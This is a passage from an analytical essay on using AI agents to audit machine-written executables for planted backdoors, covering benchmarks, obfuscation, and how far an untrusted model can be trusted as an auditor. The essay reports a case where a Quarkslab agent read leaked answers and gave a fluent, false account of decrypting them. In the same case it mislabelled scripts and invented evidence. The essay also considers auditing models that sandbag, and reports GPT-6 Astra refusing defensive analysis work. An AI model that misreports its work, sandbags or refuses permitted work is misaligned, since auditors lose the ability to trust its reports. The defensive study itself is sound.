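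It also gives little evidence about well-hidden backdoors. Grabowski and colleagues write that their backdoors "weren't particularly sophisticated" and that a skilled reverse engineer could spot them relatively easily, though they report no test with people. The condition planted in the payments function would be harder to find, because neither a keyword search nor a list of outside functions would lead to it.

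BinaryAudit also includes clean programs, and at launch the models reported nonexistent problems in them 28% of the time. For example, Gemini 3 Pro reported that an attacker could run commands through `--max-cache-ttl`, a setting for how long a server keeps stored answers. The code checks that the value is a number and never runs it. Parts of the model's explanation described code that did not exist.

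False alarms vary widely between models. On one clean copy of Sozu, described in Quesma's *Tasks / sozu-backdoor-detect-negative2*, 11 of the 14 listed models gave the right answer every time, while Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 raised a false alarm every time. A good record on clean programs doesn't show that a model can find backdoors, since a model that called everything clean would have a perfect record. GPT-5 was among the 11 but found only 2% of the backdoors.

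### What an alarm is worth

How much an auditor should trust an alarm also depends on how common backdoors are. Let d be the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the share of programs that contain a backdoor. The chance that an alarm is right is:

```
b*d / (b*d + (1 - b)*f)
```

Gemini 3.1 Pro has a detection rate of 49% and a false-alarm rate of 17%. Suppose an auditor uses it on 10,000 programs, of which 1% contain a backdoor:

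| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 programs with a backdoor | 49 | 51 |
| 9,900 clean programs | 1,683 | 8,217 |

Only 49 of the 1,732 alarms (2.8%) are correct, so the auditor would have to investigate about 35 alarms to find one backdoor. Of the 8,268 programs without an alarm, 51 contain a backdoor, so the absence of an alarm lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.6%.

GPT-5.2-Codex at its highest effort has a detection rate of 46% and a false-alarm rate of 0%, which would make every alarm right. But the 0% comes from only about 24 runs. Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gpt-5.2-codex* lists eight clean programs, and Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gpt-5.2-codex-xhigh* reports 99 runs on 33 tasks, or three per task. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would have about an 8% chance of raising no false alarms in 24 independent runs, and only 4% of its alarms would be right.

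Grabowski and colleagues want a false-alarm rate below 0.001% for practical malware detection. With b at 1% and d at 46%, that would make 99.8% of alarms right. An auditor could tolerate a much higher rate if alarms were quick to check. For example, anyone can check a report of the lighttpd backdoor by sending the server a request with that header and seeing whether the command runs. Such a request is a witness, which is evidence that others can check without trusting whoever produced it. The address that BinaryAudit requires is less useful because it shows the auditor where to look but not whether the agent is right.

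### SRE-Bench and programs that models have never seen

All of BinaryAudit's programs are well-known open-source projects, so the models were probably trained on their source code. This may help them notice code that doesn't belong, but it can also mislead them, as it seems to have done when Claude Opus 4.6 found an innocent explanation for the backdoor in dnsmasq. Models wouldn't have this familiarity with private software written by an AI system.

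In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) measured how much familiarity can help. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 the same kind of task on three file compressors, each compiled in eight ways. One was an existing public compressor with about 200 changed lines, and both models solved all eight versions for less than $3 each. On a large compressor that the researchers had written from scratch, GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven versions and GPT-5.5 solved three, at average costs of $31 and $24 respectively. Both models also solved every version of a third compressor, which was new but had only about 1,100 lines, so size and complexity matter too.

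The large compressor belongs to the team's benchmark, SRE-Bench. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing its 19 programs, which average about 16,900 lines and remain private. Compiling them in different ways, often with added protection against analysis, produced 262 executables. Each comes with six tasks that a program can grade. For a compressor, the agent has to decode six archives without seeing a decompressor. For simulated malware, it has to write a tool that undoes the damage without changing other files.

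OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 88.0% of the executables with one attempt at each and 99.2% with four. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. An executable counts as solved only if the agent completes all six tasks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The improvement covers Go and Rust as well as C and C++.

The stronger models also depend less on symbol names. Stripping the symbols lowered the scores of the four weakest models in the benchmark's public tests by 50% to 71%. The scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 fell by 10% to 15%, and GPT-6 Astra's did not fall. Better tools do not explain the difference, since Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), a leaderboard for the benchmark, reports that agents used disassembly and decompilation in nearly every run, however well they scored.

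OpenAI's figures come from runs without cybersecurity safeguards or a spending limit. Spence and colleagues also tested the models as customers get them, with up to six hours and 500 steps for each executable. GPT-6 Astra solved 149 of the 181 executables for which it produced a gradable result, but it often refused to work on the others. Its success rate is 57% if all the others count as failures. The refusals matter to an outside auditor, who may not have access to the unrestricted model. OpenAI said at the launch that it planned to loosen the safeguards for defensive work such as malware analysis.

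The games in SRE-Bench are its closest thing to a search for planted faults. Each game hides six behaviours that never occur in normal play and show nothing on the screen when triggered. The researchers also added harmless code that resembles these behaviours. For each behaviour it finds, the agent submits a list of moves, which a separate program replays. The table compares the unrestricted models on all 262 executables and on the 64 games.

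| | All, one attempt | All, four attempts | Games, one attempt | Games, four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 68.4% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 98.1% | 53.5% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9% | 61.8% | 5.1% | 15.6% |

All four models did worse on the games than overall, and the gap was widest for the two weaker ones. Still, GPT-6 Astra found all six hidden behaviours in about two-thirds of its attempts. A model like this would probably do far better on BinaryAudit than the models in Quesma's ranking.

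An agent can find a hidden behaviour without analysing the code if the executable leaks clues. In an early version of SRE-Bench, the name of a hidden behaviour was still in the executable as readable text, and an agent found the trigger by searching that text. The researchers removed the name and added a check for similar leaks.

### Why solving a challenge differs from declaring a program clean

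In each game, the agent must trigger hidden behaviours, so it knows they exist. It can prove it has found one with a single list of moves. An auditor who declares a program clean makes a claim about every possible input, which no single example can prove. An agent that has missed a backdoor may submit the same report as one that has examined a clean program.

The score for four attempts is especially easy to misread because it counts an executable as solved if any attempt succeeds, and the benchmark's private grader checks which one did. GPT-6 Astra gave both right and wrong answers for 69 of the 262 executables. Spence and colleagues did not test whether the model could pick out its own correct answer, and describe this as an open problem.

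An auditor could run an agent four times and investigate everything it reports. If each run on a clean program has a 17% chance of a false alarm and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 53%. Requiring a witness for every finding would solve much of this problem, because the auditor could discard any finding whose witness fails. Extra runs would then add real discoveries with little extra work for the auditor. They would still not show that the program is clean, since all the runs may miss the same fault.

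The auditor also has to decide what counts as a fault. Even though SRE-Bench's tasks have fixed answers, adding one sentence about how the grader judged malware cleanup raised Claude Opus 5.5's overall score from 76.3% to 82.1%. "Find anything suspicious" is much vaguer than those tasks. An agent could describe the altered payments function perfectly and not report it, because nothing in the executable shows that the total should include every payment above the limit.

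### Rebuilding Slack and a Turla backdoor

Agents can also turn an executable into source code for somebody else to inspect. *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the security company Intezer rebuilt three programs from their shipped files and the vendors' documentation: the messaging app Slack, Apple's file manager Finder, and a sample of TinyTurla-NG, a backdoor that Cisco's security researchers attribute to the hacking group Turla.

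The Turla sample has the most detailed results. Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, directed the work and produced about 3,100 lines of source code with help from the model Kimi K3. The rebuilt file has 1,072 functions and imports the same external functions as the original. BinDiff matched 1,034 of the original's 1,041 functions and rated the two files 92.8% similar.

Intezer's researchers call this score "a statement about shape". Two functions can have the same shape and behave differently, as with the one-byte change to `may_delete`. Intezer therefore also compared each rebuilt function with the original, using Binary Ninja's highest-level IR. That is a better check, but it relies on Binary Ninja decompiling both versions correctly. Zorz doesn't say how many functions passed. An auditor should at least look at the seven original functions that BinDiff could not match.

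The rebuilt Slack worked well enough for the team to add an AI autocomplete feature. Slack's client code is minified, meaning a tool has shortened the names and removed the spacing, but it is usually still much easier to read than machine code. The server software can't be downloaded, so the agents wrote a replacement based on Slack's documentation and the real app's network traffic. The replacement can show how Slack's server appears to behave from outside, but not what else Slack's server does. The rebuilt Finder still has gaps in features such as online-only files and synchronisation.

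A working copy is weak evidence about hidden behaviour. If the original Slack did something unusual only on one date, the copy could leave that out and still send messages. Intezer did not publish the time or cost of the work, so it is hard to judge whether it would be practical for an auditor to do the same for every program.

### People working with language models

People still have to understand the recovered code. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, studied how language models affect those who do this work. They surveyed 153 practitioners and observed 48 of them, half novices and half experts by their own account, for 109 hours in total. The experts averaged six years' experience and the novices two.

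Each participant analysed two programs, both with 26 functions and fewer than 500 lines. One was a server with a hard-coded administrator account and an encryption key that an attacker could guess from the time. The other was a file manager that let users read files outside their own folders and derived its encryption keys from two bytes, so there were only 65,536 possible keys. Participants had to explain in writing how an attacker could read a protected file. Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8.

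Everyone used IDA Pro and could read the code but not run it. For one of the two programs, chosen at random, they also had a plug-in that could use models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to summarise functions, suggest names and look for vulnerabilities.

Without the plug-in, experts scored an average of 4.79 and novices 3.12, so even experts missed much in a very small program. The main measure was score per minute spent. With a model's help, the novices' rate rose 98%, from about 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, and was no longer statistically different from the experts'. The experts' own rate hardly changed. Because the rate depends on speed as well as understanding, it does not show that novices with a model understood as much as experts.

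The models helped most with code that follows a published standard. Experts identified some well-known algorithms, such as Base64 decoding, up to 2.4 times faster with a model. But on two functions with custom logic, experts with a model took at least three times as long. A planted fault is custom logic by definition, so a model may contribute to an audit mainly by saving time on other code.

Earlier research suggests that the form of decompiled code greatly affects how well people can analyze it. In 2016, Yakdan and colleagues found that people solved three times as many malware-analysis tasks with DREAM++, a decompiler designed for readability, as with Hex-Rays. DREAM++ is based on DREAM, whose output had very different control flow from the original source in the SAILR experiments. Decompiled code can therefore be easier to understand without being closer to the source.

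More names do not necessarily help, though. With a model, experts recovered an average of 84 names, types and comments, up from 54, and novices recovered 67, up from 41. People who added more by hand tended to understand the program better, but there was no such relationship for those the model added. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name makes the analyst commit to an idea of what the function does. It may also be that people who understand a program find it easier to name things. The most reliable approach was to have the model summarise a function and then rename the function by hand.

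Three participants reported a nonexistent buffer overflow in the server after the model suggested one, and they spent more than three times the average time on the functions involved. People who used the vulnerability search more tended to have lower scores, although those who were already struggling may have been more likely to try it. Mistakes about what the program did were equally common with and without a model, appearing in ten written explanations each, but only people with a model described vulnerabilities that did not exist.

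The models in this study are old, and newer ones would probably make fewer false suggestions. The programs were small and were not obfuscated. As in the SRE-Bench games, participants knew there was something to find. Nobody received a clean program, so the study has no human false-alarm rate to compare with the agents' rates in BinaryAudit.

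## How far does obfuscation defeat these tools?

The programs in that study had not been obfuscated. Obfuscation deliberately makes a program harder to understand without changing its behaviour. Companies use it to protect trade secrets and licence checks, and malware authors use it to delay analysis.

### What obfuscation does to a program

The table lists five common techniques and the stage of recovery that each disturbs.

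| Technique | Change to the program | What it disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| Flattened control flow | A central loop chooses which block of code runs next | Structuring, because loops and `if` statements turn into one large `switch` |
| Opaque predicates | Extra conditions always come out the same way, but this is hard to see | The control-flow graph, which gains false branches |
| Rewritten arithmetic | Longer calculations replace short ones | Data-flow analysis |
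| Encrypted strings | The program decrypts its text only while running | Searches for telling words |
| Private virtual machine | An interpreter runs code in an invented instruction set | Disassembly and lifting |

Flattening the payments function would place its six blocks side by side. Each block would store the number of the next one and return to the central loop, so a reader would have to follow the numbers to see that the function loops over a list.

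A simple opaque predicate tests whether `n * (n + 1)` is odd. One of two consecutive whole numbers is always even, so their product is always even and the code guarded by the test never runs. A decompiler that can't prove this prints the dead code as if it could run. *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks* (2026) describes the combination of opaque predicates and control-flow flattening as much more complex than either alone.

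Analysts can often recover encrypted strings by running the program's own decryption routine. Code protected by a private virtual machine takes more work to recover, because the decompiler shows only the interpreter and the protected code looks like data. The analyst has to work out the virtual machine's invented instructions and write a lifter for them. Mo, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *ShieldedCode* that conventional virtualization tools often produce regular patterns, which help the analyst.

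Rewritten arithmetic is the easiest technique to show. Here is the addition from the payments function, before and after:

```c
total = total + x;                        /* before */
total = (total ^ x) + 2 * (total & x);    /* after  */
```

The operator `^` adds two numbers in binary without carrying, and `&` finds the positions that produce a carry. Doubling the result of `&` moves each carry one place to the left. For 5 and 3, `^` gives 6 and `&` gives 1, which doubles to 2, and 6 + 2 is 8.

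To undo this, a tool proposes a shorter expression and asks a solver for 32-bit values on which the two differ:

```
(total ^ x) + 2 * (total & x)  ≠  total + x
```

The solver finds no input values for which the obfuscated expression and the plain addition give different results, so the tool can safely restore the addition. GooMBA, which works inside the Hex-Rays decompiler, simplifies expressions with algebraic rules and uses the same kind of solver check on the results. Real obfuscators may layer many obfuscating rewrites, and the solver can then run out of time.

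### Effects on decompilers

*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) applied six kinds of obfuscation to 2,092 C and C++ programs, separately and in every combination. It used the BLEU score to measure how much the resulting pseudo-C overlapped with pseudo-C from the original programs. Fake branches reduced the overlap to 33%, while replacing instructions with equivalents left it at 87%. Halstead effort was about twice as high with the fake branches. D810, a rule-based tool that works inside Hex-Rays, raised the overlap for fake branches to 60%.

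Language models gave mixed results on the same pseudo-C. DeepSeek-R1 raised the overlap for fake branches to 51% and cut the Halstead effort by 63%. On the replaced instructions, where there was little to clean up, it lowered the overlap from 87% to 69%. ChatDEOB, a much smaller model trained to remove obfuscation, reached 64% on fake branches and 89% on replaced instructions. The benchmark uses similarity scores to estimate whether the cleaned code kept its meaning and never runs it, so an auditor can't conclude from these figures that any of the output was correct.

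Neural decompilers show a similar pattern. *ALT4Decompile* (2025), which recovers a function's loops before a model writes the C code, found that control-flow flattening and fake branches did the most damage to every method it tested, and instruction substitution the least. The LLM4Decompile paper had reported that re-executability fell by more than 70% under the first two, and it called its models unsuitable for obfuscated code. Mächtle and colleagues later recovered much of the loss through further training and better selection. On real software, obfuscation sometimes made the disassembler fail, which left the model without reliable input.

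### Agents on contest puzzles

An agent can do more than a decompiler, because it can run the program, change it and write its own tools. *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection* (Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 24 puzzles from 2025 hacking contests. Each puzzle required the agent to recover a secret text from an executable, and most used some form of protection. With up to three attempts per puzzle, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro solved 19, Claude Code 15 and Codex 14.

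When a program unpacked itself at run time, the agents often got past this by copying the unpacked code from memory. When a program stopped because it detected a debugger, they removed the check. Heavy changes to control flow caused more trouble. On one such puzzle, Claude Code and Codex kept returning to standard methods that did not suit it, and only ChatGPT succeeded, after more than four hours.

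Making decompilation fail is a poor defence against AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex. When Nishizaka and colleagues took away the agents' decompiler, the outcome stayed the same on 20 of the 24 puzzles, and three of the other four became solvable. The agents and people also found different puzzles hard. Claude Code and Codex each took under 15 minutes to solve one protected puzzle that only 0.7% of contest teams had solved. No agent solved another puzzle, which 0.4% of teams had solved.

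### SRE-Bench's protected programs

SRE-Bench tests protection on larger programs, including games, file compressors, simulated malware, network software and firmware. The team compiled each of the 16 non-firmware programs in eight unprotected ways. It then applied eight different combinations of protection to one of each program's builds (optimised, stripped and with its libraries included). The remaining six executables are firmware.

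Vals AI's *ReverseEngBench* (2026), the benchmark's original page, mentions more than ten protections. Spence and colleagues now count 44, including obfuscated code, encrypted text, private virtual machines and checks for debuggers. More than half have no public implementation that a model could have learned from. An agent can score one point on each of an executable's six tasks.

The table gives results for the models as customers get them, with safeguards and limits on time and steps. The costs cover every run, but the other figures cover only runs that produced a gradable result.

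| Model | Fully solved | Score on protected programs (of 6) | Cost per point, unprotected | Cost per point, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.3% | 5.73 | $2.15 | $3.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 2.50 | $6.52 | $22.39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 26.9% | 0.32 | $6.93 | $105.79 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0.33 | $7.22 | $66.98 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8% | 0.11 | $11.02 | $138.54 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.9% | 0.02 | $18.56 | $654.31 |
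| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.8% | 0.08 | $0.34 | $6.77 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 0.00 | $79.51 | no points |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 4.69 on the unprotected build to 2.50 on the protected version, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 5.33 to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra lost only 0.10 points, but its figures exclude the games and firmware because none of its runs on them produced a gradable result.

The type of protection mattered for GPT-5.6 Sol, which averaged 3.1 points when a program decrypted all its code at startup and 2.1 when it decrypted the code piece by piece. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 5.25 on every combination, and the weaker models' scores were too low for a comparison.

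The rise in cost per point is probably somewhat exaggerated, because half of the unprotected executables still had their symbols while all the protected ones were stripped. Higher spending did not reliably bring better results. Vals AI notes that the most expensive runs were mostly on protected programs that the agent never solved.

Protection had less effect when the developers ran their own models without safeguards or spending limits. The next table shows how often one attempt solved all six tasks. The last column is an average over the eight combinations of protection.

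| Model | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.2% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9% | 51.8% |

Protection reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's successes by about a quarter in this test, but cut its score almost in half in the public test. The limits probably explain part of the difference, but the two tests also used different agent software and measures of success.

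### Quarkslab's experiment

In early 2026, a customer told the security company Quarkslab that language models had made obfuscation useless. The customer had seen a model recover hidden text from one of its protected libraries. Quarkslab, which has an interest in the answer because it develops protection software, spent a couple of weeks testing the claim.

The team gave Claude Code a series of increasingly protected programs and asked it to recover the hidden text and write a script that could do so on its own. Most sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, and later ones used Opus 5. One program held three short texts and the other six encrypted ones. Both were for ARM processors, so the agent could not run them directly on its Intel-type computer. The team would count a protection as successful if the agent used up 80 minutes, gave up, or settled on a wrong answer. Recovering text from protected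 code took about 45 minutes on average.

Quarkslab saw the agent work around protections but never remove one. The agent found the encrypted data, then either copied the relevant decryption code into Python and ran it there, or ran the program in an emulator. It did not need to understand the surrounding control flow.

The experiment went wrong in three ways. First, the agent found answers outside the program. The team had accidentally left a list of the hidden texts in one workspace, and the agent returned the texts with a fluent account of a decryption it hadn't performed. In a related test, it read the answer from a server running on the same computer.

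The agent also settled on false explanations early. Some protections check for debuggers by opening files and testing permissions, and the agent mistook these checks for spyware. It repeated this explanation through the rest of the analysis and sometimes invented evidence for it. An auditor could easily receive the same false alarm about a harmless protected program.

Finally, some of the scripts did not match their descriptions. One was labelled an emulator but only printed the answer. The agent had found that answer through real analysis elsewhere, by noticing that a long calculation gave the same result for any input. Other scripts had no real analysis behind them. The reports were equally confident in every case, so an auditor would have to rerun the analysis on a clean machine to tell whether the work had been done.

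Quarkslab concluded that obfuscation still multiplies the effort an attacker needs. Its post gives no success rates for the different protections, so readers can't tell by how much.

### Is obfuscation now pointless?

SRE-Bench's figures support the view of Quarkslab's customer for the best models. At the prices in the first table, six points with GPT-6 Astra cost about $13 on an unprotected program and $19 on a protected one. The extra $6 will not stop anyone who cares about the program. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the same points cost about $39 unprotected and $134 protected.

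Obfuscation did little to hide planted behaviour from the unrestricted GPT-6 Astra in SRE-Bench's games, though the model had advance notice that there was something to find. Half of the 64 game executables were protected. The model solved 62 of the 64 within four attempts, so it solved at least 30 of the 32 protected ones. This result bears on the objection that running a program to get around its protections works well for text that the program decrypts anyway, but not for a planted condition that never triggers.

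Obfuscation is more effective when the attacker or auditor has a weaker model, or a strong one that refuses the work. Its effectiveness also depends on how many programs need to be analysed. Spence and colleagues cite about 732,000 new malicious samples reported each day, which would cost about $14 million a day to analyse at $19 each. Someone auditing a single commissioned program does not face costs on that scale.

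Results also differ on whether a larger budget or more reasoning helps. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 contest puzzles. The agents usually recovered a program's structure but failed to understand its logic, and increasing either one fixed few of those failures. In SRE-Bench, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol solved about 6% of executables at medium effort and 56% at maximum effort, using roughly eight times as many tokens. Some failures evidently come from a lack of effort and others from a lack of ability, and obfuscation that exploits a lack of ability works only until a better model appears.

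### What an auditor can refuse

Unlike a malware analyst, who has to work with whatever the attacker sends, an auditor of commissioned software can agree on conditions before development starts and reject an executable that is obfuscated, lacks symbols or cannot be rebuilt from its source.

The ban on obfuscation has the largest measured benefit for an auditor without the best model, as the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 show. It would also prevent false alarms like those in Quarkslab's experiment. Requiring symbols helps weaker models most. The supplier can put the symbols in a separate file and still ship a stripped program to customers. A dishonest supplier could include false names, but an auditor can rebuild the program to check whether they come from the source.

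The requirement to rebuild is the most important of the three. If the auditor can reproduce the executable byte for byte with an ordinary compiler, any obfuscation must be in the source or the build instructions, where it is much easier to see.

Some suppliers have good reasons to protect a widely distributed product. They could give the auditor the unprotected build, the protection tool and its settings. The auditor would review the unprotected build, apply the protection and compare the result with the product. If the tool adds random variation, the supplier would also have to keep the random values the same in both runs.

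Buyers of standard commercial products rarely have this much influence. Spence and colleagues report that 46.5% of the vulnerabilities in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws come from vendors that don't release source code. A buyer who can't refuse such a product can at least isolate it from sensitive data.

These three conditions keep a program within the range where decompilers and agents work best, but they don't show that it is safe. The planted condition in the payments function needs no obfuscation, so it would remain even if all three were met.

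### Recognising obfuscation

To enforce a ban, the auditor has to recognise obfuscated code. Encryption is fairly easy to spot by measuring entropy, which is high when every byte value is about equally common:

```
H = - (p0 log2 p0 + p1 log2 p1 + ... + p255 log2 p255)
```

Here p0 to p255 are the shares of each possible byte value, and values that never occur add nothing. Encrypted data comes close to the maximum of 8 bits per byte, while ordinary machine code is usually nearer 6. Compressed images also score high, so the auditor has to check what the data is for.

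Other signs are more ambiguous. A large central loop could be flattened control flow or an ordinary interpreter for a scripting language. Even standard compilers produce arithmetic that looks obfuscated. To divide a 32-bit unsigned number by 10, they often generate something like this, because multiplication is faster than division:

```c
result = ((uint64_t)n * 3435973837) >> 35;
```

Language models have not been shown to settle such cases. In a pilot for *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?*, GPT-4o judged whether each of 500 functions contained a particular kind of obfuscation and agreed with human experts 95.2% of the time. But 489 of the functions did contain it, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 97.8%. Of the 11 that did not, GPT-4o said "yes" to three. It also had the unobfuscated version of each function for comparison, which an auditor would not have.

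The auditor can avoid much of this uncertainty by requiring the supplier to explain any function that the auditor's tools cannot recover and that does not match a rebuild. This requirement would apply whether or not anyone intended to hide something.

Machine-optimised code is a harder case because it can be unreadable for a good reason. A strict rule that rebuilding must produce identical code would reject the GPU kernels that GPT-6 Astra translated, because repeated runs produced different code. But a general exception for optimised code would give a dishonest supplier an easy excuse.

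A narrower exception could cover only named functions for which the supplier provides a plain version and a proof that it is equivalent to the shipped one. The auditor would read the plain version and check the proof independently. The supplier should also have to show that the shipped version is faster, since obfuscation usually slows code down. Speed alone would not be enough, because a planted condition may take only a few instructions, so even a very fast function can contain one. Where there is no proof, the auditor can insist on the compiler's version and accept the loss of speed.

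## Can an untrusted model safely help to audit another model's program?

For a large program, another language model will probably do much of this checking. That model can miss faults and raise false alarms, as the agents in BinaryAudit did, and it may come from the same company as the model that wrote the program. A cautious auditor will therefore treat it as untrusted and accept its statements only when something else confirms them, so its usefulness depends on which statements the auditor can check.

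### Findings a reviewer can check

Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes a flaw that Claude found in Ghidra Server, which lets a team of analysts share their work. The server sends each user a random token to sign, but if the reply contains no signature, it skips the check and lets the user in. Calif published the lines of code responsible, a demonstration and a fix. Anyone can easily confirm the flaw by running the demonstration on their own copy of the server, so the result doesn't depend on whether Claude is trustworthy. The demonstration doesn't show whether the flaw was deliberate. Calif notes that it may resemble a backdoor in its effect, but that there is no evidence anyone put it there on purpose.

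Other kinds of output are harder to confirm:

| What the model provides | How to check it without trusting the model | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| An input that triggers a crash or hidden behaviour | Run the executable on it | Whether the fault is deliberate |
| The address of a suspicious function | Read that function | Whether other functions are worse |
| Decompiled code | Recompile it or compare its behaviour with the original's | Inputs outside the comparison |
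| A formal proof | Run a proof checker | Whether it proves the right thing |
| Names, comments and summaries | Read the code they describe | Most of the work |
| "I found nothing" | Repeat the audit | Everything |

A decompilation can be only partly checked, because a byte match or a checker such as Faultless can sometimes confirm its behaviour but not the names it assigns.

Summaries are a bigger problem, because an auditor can confirm one only by reading the code it was meant to save them from reading. Some parts of a summary are more reliable than others. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which studied language models as vulnerability auditors, found that they made almost no errors about a program's local structure and erred instead in judgment. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found a similar weakness in explanations. On faulty HumanEval programs, GPT-4o described the symptom correctly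 98.2% of the time but named the right type of bug only 59.1% of the time. Newer models probably do better. Still, an auditor has more reason to believe a model's claim that one function calls another than its claim that the call is harmless.

A model's report that it found nothing is the hardest to check because it comes with nothing to run or read. The model may have searched thoroughly, badly or hardly at all. It could also work below its ability without disclosing this, and its benchmark score would then be a poor guide to how well it did this audit.

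This weakens the calculation in which a report of no backdoor lowered the risk from 1% to 0.6%. That calculation relies on the model detecting backdoors in the real program as often as it does in the benchmark. An auditor can partly test whether it does by planting known faults in copies of the program and counting how many the model finds. If the model misses most of them, its failure to find a backdoor in the original is very little evidence that none exists. If it finds them all, the auditor learns only that it can detect faults of that kind, which may be easier to find than a carefully hidden backdoor.

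### Jobs an untrusted model can hold

The safest job for an untrusted model is to search for inputs that trigger a fault. If the search is poor or faked, the auditor loses time and money but is not misled. The same applies to writing proofs, and to decompiling functions when a separate program compares the result with the original. A model can also write the auditor's tools, as one did with Kuna, because the auditor can test a finished tool on programs whose source is available and then keep using that version.

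The auditor has to run these checks outside the model's control. Some of the scripts in Quarkslab's experiment only printed an answer, and a script like that would pass any test that the model itself ran and reported.

Letting an untrusted model decide what to read first is riskier. A poor ranking only wastes time if the auditor eventually reads every function. But an auditor who stops after the top twenty is relying on the model's judgment that the rest are harmless, which is as hard to confirm as a report that it found nothing. Leaving out functions that match an audited version byte for byte is much safer, because an ordinary program can make that comparison.

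For the same reason, an untrusted model should not be able to close the audit or discard findings from other tools. It can give reasons for discarding a finding, which a person can then check.

### Adding a second model

When one reviewer may have missed something, people usually ask another. A second model costs little compared with a human expert. If it comes from a different company, its training probably differed somewhat, and anyone who tampered with the first model may not have had access to it. It may also detect faults that the first consistently misses.

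All this depends on the two models making different mistakes. Suppose each misses a fault with probability p, and let r be the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss it is:

```
P(both miss) = p² + r p(1 - p)
```

The first term is the chance that both reviewers miss a fault if their misses are independent. The second is the covariance of the misses, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. At r = 1 the two models always miss the same faults, and the formula reduces to p, so the second review adds nothing.

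| Correlation r | Both miss, if each misses 50% | Both miss, if each misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 32.5% | 3.7% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |

When two reviewers tend to miss the same faults, the number that slip past both rises by a larger factor if the reviewers are good. If their misses have a correlation of r = 0.6 and each model misses half the faults, both will miss 1.6 times as many of the same faults as two independent reviewers would. If each misses a tenth, the overlap is 6.4 times as large as it would be for independent reviewers.

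### Do different models make different mistakes?

The most direct measurement comes from a small experiment in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026). It used 30 samples of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean, each with five planted errors. Claude reviewed the samples in new sessions that did not include the original conversation, and models from other companies reviewed them too.

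In one round of reviews, Claude missed 94 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. They both missed 65 of the same errors, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. Replacing one of two Claude reviews with a GPT-5.4 review reduced the number of errors missed by both reviews from 86 to 65. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come more from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than from it being a different model. The correlation is only a rough estimate because Song could not verify some of the records of Claude's reviews, and a program matched the findings to the planted errors without anyone checking the matches by hand.

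Larger studies have found that models' errors are strongly correlated on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs, so the two best models available may be a worse pair than their separate scores suggest.

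*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured forecasting errors on 568 questions. The errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The formula above cannot use these figures directly because it requires correlations between misses, and these are correlations between the sizes of errors.

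AI-written versions of the same program can fail together more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program. In the new experiment, coding agents using models from several companies wrote the program in three languages. The researchers then ran a million random inputs through the 48 versions that had passed an initial test. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from ambiguous or especially difficult parts of the specification.

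Adding versions still helped. Single versions failed on an average of 387 inputs. When three versions voted on each answer, the average fell to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed. Voting would also defeat a planted condition that, like the one in the payments function, changes only the result and appears in only one version, but it would not stop a backdoor that sends data elsewhere before the vote.

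Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit. They tested twelve models on 224 programming problems and had groups of five programs vote. Voting raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When the programs came from a single model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Changing the programming language or the prompt mattered much less than changing the model.

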